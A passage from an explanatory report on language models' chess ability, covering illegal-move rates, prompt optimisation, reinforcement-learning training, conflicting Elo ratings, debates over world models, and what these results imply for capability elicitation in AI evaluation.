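Retries roughly measure how well the models follow the rules. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 per game on average, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10% to 20% of them came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was ignoring a check, which suggests that the model had lost track of an attacking piece or hadn't looked for it.

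The Gemini rate is in the same range as that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is striking after more than two years of progress. In Acher's games against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct averaged 0.16 illegal outputs per game, most of them resignations. We can't say which model was more reliable, because Acher stopped each game at the first illegal output, while Game Arena counts repeated failures and formatting errors.

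### Automatic searches for a better prompt

Lesort and colleagues tested the newest of these models in an October 2026 study of automatic prompt optimisation, in which software repeatedly changes a prompt, tries it on practice problems and keeps the versions that score best. They used six optimisation programs and 1,118 Lichess puzzles, half for optimising the prompts and half for the final test. A model had to find every move of a solution to get credit.

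The strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55.4% of the test puzzles with a one-sentence instruction. The researchers used it to help rewrite the prompts for eight other models, four of which improved significantly:

| Model | Original prompt | Best optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% |

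The largest gain was 7.57 percentage points, and the other three gains were around two points. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 didn't improve significantly. One optimiser lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

The researchers ran more than 40 comparisons, with three runs each and no correction for the number of tests, so chance alone should produce about two false positives. They found 14 significant gains, too many for chance to explain. DeepSeek's improvement is the least certain because it rests on only one of the six optimisers.

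The best prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were short, about 930 characters, and more than three-quarters of the text was examples. That fits Dynomight's success with examples on GPT-4o. However, when the researchers gave one of these prompts to seven other models, five did worse. A prompt that helps one model may hurt another, which is a problem for any chess test that gives every model the same prompt.

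Better puzzle scores also didn't clearly lead to better play. The researchers had each model play up to ten moves against Stockfish from ten starting positions and measured regret in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Flash Lite's average regret fell from 56.0 to 52.7, which could easily be chance, and its illegal answers rose from 5 in 278 attempts to 10 in 267. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 17.9 with its original prompt. Ten moves from a standard opening may be too few to show much, because the Game Arena researchers found that models start to diverge in the middle of the game.

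The optimisers could change the instructions and the examples, but every prompt gave the position as FEN, with a list of legal moves and no game history. They therefore couldn't make the changes that had helped most in earlier tests, such as supplying the full game record or having the model repeat it. The small gains are good evidence about the effect of wording in a fixed format, but they don't show that prompts matter little in chess.

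### Training a general model to play

*ChessArena* used three stages of further training to try to improve the chess play of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The first stage used conversations about chess rules and tactics, and the second used selected moves and reasoning from games between stronger models. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried moves and received rewards based on Stockfish's evaluation.

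| | Qwen3-8B | After the first two stages | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChessArena* rating | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Legal moves without a list | 9.8% | 66.3% | 87.6% |
| Top-three moves with a list | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |

The training made a large difference, and the final model had the highest rating among the non-reasoning models. But without a list of legal moves, it chose a top-three move only 20.2% of the time, half as often as with the list. The researchers say it may be relying on memorised patterns, and suggest more chess in an earlier stage of training as one remedy.

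Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with chess puzzles. According to Lesort and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning stopped improving the models once they solved 25% to 30% of the puzzles. Hwang and colleagues suggested that general-purpose base models can't track the board well enough for reinforcement learning to improve them further. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model already gives some of the time, and a model that loses track of the pieces will rarely find the right move in a difficult position.

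Their explanation, that the models lack board knowledge, is still a hypothesis. One could test it by taking two copies of a base model, training one on a large collection of game records, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If the copy trained on game records got well past 30%, missing board knowledge would be the likely cause. Karvonen's small models learned to track the board from game records alone, which suggests that this copy might do so.

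### One model with three ratings

OpenAI's o3 took part in all three rating contests, and its three ratings are very far apart.

| Test | Rating of o3 | What fixes the scale | What o3 received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | 758 (low effort) | Dragon engine levels, matched to chess.com | Board and legal moves on request, no history |
| *ChessArena* | 1948 | New players start at 1500 | FEN and the last ten moves |
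| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 1009 | DeepSeek V3.2 set at 0 | FEN and the full game record |

The rating scales of LLM Chess and *ChessArena* differ by more than a constant. The random mover is rated −122 on LLM Chess and 1524 in *ChessArena*, while o3 is 880 points above it on LLM Chess and 424 above it in *ChessArena*. The two tests ran o3 with different effort settings, prompts and opponents, and *ChessArena* estimated each rating from only about 30 games.

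Acher's estimate of 1750 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is on another scale, because he based it on the estimated ratings of weakened Stockfish settings. The Qwen model's 1776 in *ChessArena* is not comparable, because a player making random moves would be only about 250 points behind on that scale. Gemini 3 Pro's 1325 is its lead over DeepSeek V3.2, so Gemini would get about 1825 on Acher's scale if DeepSeek would get 500, and about 1525 if DeepSeek would get 200.

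Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe a way to place models on an outside scale by matching them against several Stockfish skill levels and using ratings from the CCRL engine list. They warn that this becomes less reliable for models much stronger or weaker than the engine settings. Their leaderboard reports only the internal ratings. Even a calibrated rating would need care, because Karvonen found that Stockfish's stronger settings play well below their official ratings when they have very little time. To compare it with 1750, a tester would have to use Acher's engine version, settings and search depth.

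*ChessArena* reports that no language model, including o3, could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that imitates human amateurs and has a Lichess rating of about 1600. Ruoss and colleagues had given gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model from 2023, a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. If the two ratings are roughly comparable, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was probably a little better than Maia-1100 and therefore better than the reasoning models of mid-2025. But this is only suggestive, because ratings from games against people and against programs can differ by hundreds of points.

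Puzzle scores aren't directly comparable either, because each group chose its own puzzles. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues gave it with full game records. In *ChessArena* o3 solved 55.6%, and in the prompt study Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4%. The prompt study included many hard puzzles, rated up to 2800. Running a current model on the puzzles used by Ruoss and colleagues would remove the difference in puzzles.

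Game Arena's ratings only cover models up to February 2026, and the prompt study deliberately favoured cheap models, so neither shows how well the most capable models of October 2026 play.

### Whether the 2023 results can be repeated

The best comparison would put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct into Game Arena with a plain PGN prompt, or play it directly against Gemini 3 Pro. It is probably too late, because OpenAI's shutdown date for the model, 28 September 2026, has passed. Unless OpenAI postponed the shutdown or makes an exception, outsiders can no longer use the model, because OpenAI has never released it for others to run.

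Researchers can no longer run the experiments that might have explained why absurd move sequences made gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play worse. They can still check the published results against each other, replay the games that testers saved, and test newer models on the same positions or against Stockfish at the same settings.

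## What a failure through a chat interface can show about ability

People who watched ChatGPT make illegal moves in early 2023 often concluded that language models couldn't play chess. After gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct began winning games that September, others concluded that the earlier testers had asked in the wrong way. That reasoning predates the chess results.

### Branwen's rule

Gwern Branwen, who had suggested the GPT-2 chess project to Shawn Presser, tested GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. His page about the model has a section titled "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means having the model produce text. He had tweeted the same sentence by 18 July 2020, when a commenter quoted it in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*. In the tweet, he added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked.

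Saying that a model can play chess means that it plays under some conditions, so one set of conditions that works is enough to show that it can. A failure shows only that the conditions the tester tried didn't work. Branwen compares this to giving a child an IQ test. It's hard to get a top score by accident, but a child who is angry with the psychologist can easily get a low one.

He gave examples from outside chess. GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompting raised the score above 70%. In French-to-English translation, a prompt with ten examples did worse than one that only labelled the two languages, apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue. Examples of the output format also made gpt-3.5-turbo play chess worse in the MATS tests.

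### When a success or a failure is informative

A success can also mislead, because a model that fails in most of its games may still finish a few without an illegal move. One clean game posted online therefore doesn't show that the model plays reliably. In a LessWrong discussion of Branwen's rule, one commenter asked whether a model understands gravity if it gives the right theory 10% of the time and irrelevant text 70% of the time. Nobody had a clear definition of knowledge that would settle this, and for most purposes the success rate is more useful than a yes-or-no answer.

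The tester may also supply part of the skill, as when a person checks the game record at every turn or a program blocks illegal moves. Fine-tuning can even teach the model a skill it didn't have, as it probably did for Qwen3-8B in the *ChessArena* training.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that better prompts have another problem. Some users had prompted GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real". Davis tried a version with three more examples and the option of answering "I don't know". GPT-3 then sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. A prompt that fixes reported failures may cause others, so a tester has to try it on the whole task.

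If we applied Branwen's rule strictly, no failure would ever count against an ability, so nobody could show that a model lacked one. But failures can make an ability less likely without disproving it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can play chess, and that any one prompt would reveal the skill 30% of the time if the model had it. After one failure the probability that the model can play falls to 41%, and after five independent failures it falls to 14%.

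Five chat prompts with slightly different wording may all fail for the same reason, so they are not independent tests. A prompt that has already worked on a similar model is a more informative test. Text-davinci-003's illegal outputs from a grandmaster game record were better evidence of inability than GPT-4's loss with Slatton's board descriptions, because the game record had worked for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and nobody had shown that the descriptions worked for any model.

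### Two models with similar names

Branwen's rule is about one model. The wins by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct prove that it could play chess, but not that ChatGPT, which ran on other models, had the same skill.

Arguments that a chat model has hidden chess ability sometimes rely on results from a different model. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* includes a later note saying that the post is out of date and understates ChatGPT's chess abilities, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at 1800 to 2000 Elo. The post's original six games were in some ways better evidence about ChatGPT, because they compared two ways of prompting the same GPT-3.5 chat model.

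The completion model's success makes it more likely that a related chat model has some of the skill, and gives testers a reason to look for it. To find out, they have to hold the model fixed and change the prompt, as the MATS researchers did with gpt-3.5-turbo and Dynomight did with GPT-4o. Both found that the model had some skill that the original prompt did not bring out, though for gpt-3.5-turbo a large gap in legal moves remained.

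*Debunking the Chessboard* points out that people using ChatGPT's web page also couldn't set the temperature or the maximum length of the answer, so nobody knows which settings were used for the failures they posted. Acher's own games suggest that temperature could have affected the results.

The early failures are good evidence about the product as people used it, but weak evidence about what the underlying model could do. Someone who tried to play chess with ChatGPT in February 2023 was going to get illegal moves, and a company deciding whether to offer such a game would need to know that.

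### One rating for all language models

The opposite mistake is to assume that language models in general play at 1800 Elo. Acher mentions the claim that GPT could beat 99% of players, and a LessWrong commenter wrote that "GPT-3.5" played at 1800, as if every model with that name did. Only one of the four OpenAI models Acher tested came near that level, as did only one of Dynomight's 13 models when all of them got the same query.

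Most of the other models were tested with only one prompt, so their failures don't show that they can't play under any prompt. But there is another reason to expect many models to fail. Acher didn't test Llama 2, Falcon or Mistral, three open models of the time, because he doubted that their developers had trained them on chess games. If he was right, they would have had little chess skill for a better prompt to bring out.

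Even gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating applies only to play from a game record, at a low temperature, in games that began normally. In a Fischer Random game, the same model suggested an illegal move on the second turn, which a person rated 1800 would hardly ever do.

### Illegal moves and world models

The early public debate about the episode was mostly about reasoning. Joel Eriksson, who had shared code for playing the model against Stockfish, addressed a tweet to "others who claim LLMs are incapable of reasoning, and don't create world models", naming the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A world model is an internal representation of a situation, such as which pieces are on which squares. The hidden-capabilities post concluded from a single game that GPT-3.5 had an internal board and fully understood the rules, because at least six black pieces contributed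 to the checkmate in the final position.

Marcus replied to the early claims by saying that reports of illegal moves were common, and he asked about the methods and sample size. These were fair questions, since the results came from a handful of games. He also shared the claim about random opening moves that Acher couldn't reproduce, and the tweet had disappeared by the time Acher wrote his post. Acher disagreed with Eriksson's conclusions but took the results as a challenge to replicate.

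Acher found it "mind-blowing" that a text-completion program could play chess so well, but he thought the remaining illegal moves showed that it hadn't fully learned the rules. He regarded them as a kind of hallucination and worried about similar errors in military uses. Only a few of the illegal outputs he counted broke the rules of chess.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. One long legal game is strong evidence that a model can play legal chess, and later mistakes don't refute that. Branwen's rule applies to this claim. The reverse is true of the claim that the model always follows the rules, because a single illegal move refutes it and legal games can only make it more likely. Someone who wants to rely on a model usually cares more about the second claim.

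In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an essay of June 2025, Marcus makes a stronger claim than that language models are unreliable at chess. He argues that they never form a proper model of the board, so they can play common openings by statistics but get lost in the middlegame, where few positions are in their training data. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a game in which it tried to make that move. In another game he describes, o3 tried to move a pinned pawn. He also quotes Acher, who had forced illegal moves from o3 after four and six moves and saw "no apparent progress in chess" among reasoning models.

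The queen example is good evidence that stating a rule and following it are separate skills. It's weaker evidence that the model has no board representation. Marcus wrote that Othello was the only solid case he knew of such a representation, but Karvonen's work on small chess models had already supplied another. Balogh and Jelasity's later attacks also suggest that an illegal move needn't mean the model lacks one.

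He defines a world model as a persistent, stable representation that a program updates as things change, like the list of pieces in Stockfish. A language model playing from a game record recomputes whatever it knows about the position from the text, so it arguably lacks a world model in this sense, whether or not its moves are legal.

In *GPT-5* (August 2025), Marcus wrote that Acher had quickly confirmed that OpenAI's new model still struggled with the rules, and he counted chess among the areas where it failed in the same ways as its predecessors. This conflicts less with the benchmark results than it seems to. In *ChessArena*, o3 chose a legal move in 98% of positions when it received the FEN without a list of legal moves. If that rate held throughout a game, about 55% of games would contain an illegal move within 40 moves, and someone trying to provoke one would probably succeed sooner.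 The view that nothing was improving is harder to defend now, because the best models in Game Arena's 2026 contest hardly ever needed a retry.

### Does a random opponent make a model play badly?

A LessWrong discussion after Dynomight's tests shows how hard it can be to agree on what a failure means. One participant reported that most games between language models and a program that chose random legal moves ended in draws, and that the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, won 47% of its games. Kolasani and colleagues later used the same kind of test in LLM Chess.

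Another participant doubted that this measured the models' chess ability. OpenAI had trained on a very large number of games, and a random opponent's silly moves might lead a model to play as if it were continuing a game between bad players. This is Carlini's imitation explanation, applied to the opponent's moves instead of the opening.

The first participant answered that the training data should contain games in which a good program easily beats one that moves at random, so a model continuing such a game ought to win. The sceptic had hardly ever seen a record of random play, and pointed out that OpenAI had left weaker players' games out of its chess data. The first participant then found a game on Reddit in which a person beat an opponent that moved at random. They disagreed about whether this game was relevant, since only one of the two players moved at random.

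That distinction helps explain the results in the earlier sections. Karvonen's small model played much worse after random moves by both sides, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct easily beat an opponent that moved at random in Acher's tests. When one side in the record plays well and the other plays nonsense, the model seems able to continue the first side's good play, even if its training data had few such records.

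Against a random mover, GPT-4 won nearly every game it finished legally in Acher's test but none in LLM Chess, so the random opponent can't explain the difference. Seeing a random opponent's moves also seems unlikely to have hurt the newer models, because o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini blundered less when Kolasani and colleagues added the earlier moves to the prompt. The draws in LLM Chess more probably came from how the test presented the game, or from the models' inability to force checkmate.

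The participants also disagreed about which ability they wanted to test. The sceptic cited DeepMind's chess network as proof that this kind of model can learn the game. Another participant replied that the interesting question was whether a general language model could play as a beginner does, by understanding the rules and thinking the position through. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's success with game records is poor evidence of that ability, because the model had probably learned from a huge number of games. A third participant, a serious player, lowered his opinion of language models considerably, because he had expected any competent reasoner to beat random moves when given the board and a list of legal moves.

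### What evaluators ask for now

The MATS researchers applied the chess results most directly to AI evaluation. They wrote that evaluators usually estimate the most a model can do by choosing a reasonable prompt, collecting good examples in that format, fine-tuning the model on them and measuring the result. The evaluators then assume that other formats would give similar results, and conclude that nobody else could get much more out of the model for much less money. The researchers' two layouts of the same chess games gave very different results, contradicting that assumption. They therefore argued that fine-tuning can't give a reliable upper limit unless the evaluator also searches over formats, which is harder for tasks where nobody knows what a good format looks like.

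*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, defines capability elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with fine-tuning, prompting or more computing time, using about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. One reason to try this hard is that someone may discover a better technique after the company releases the model, which may show that the release lacked sufficient safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that there will always be some way to improve the score, and that how much effort is enough remains an open question.

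Putting this burden on the evaluator makes sense for dangerous abilities, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks one may be far worse than doing some extra testing. A mistake about a chess bot matters less, so testing the ordinary product may be enough.

The same concern applies to published AI research beyond chess. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about a testing set-up unless it comes with the elicitation conditions. The study considers leaving out these conditions typical of the literature. It traces the concern to Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that evaluate AI models, and to the UK's AI Security Institute. METR found in 2024 that on certain tasks in which models act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

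Recent chess tests have adopted parts of this practice. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give each model both FEN and the full game record, and Lesort and colleagues optimised prompts separately for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes detailed conditions for a benchmark in which a model must find the single best move in a position. The model submits the start and end squares through a software tool, and only an exact match counts. If the model reaches its own output limit before submitting a move, the program prompts it to continue. If it uses up the token budget, the program prompts it for its best move immediately, at the lowest reasoning effort. LLM Chess, by contrast, counted some slow answers as losses.
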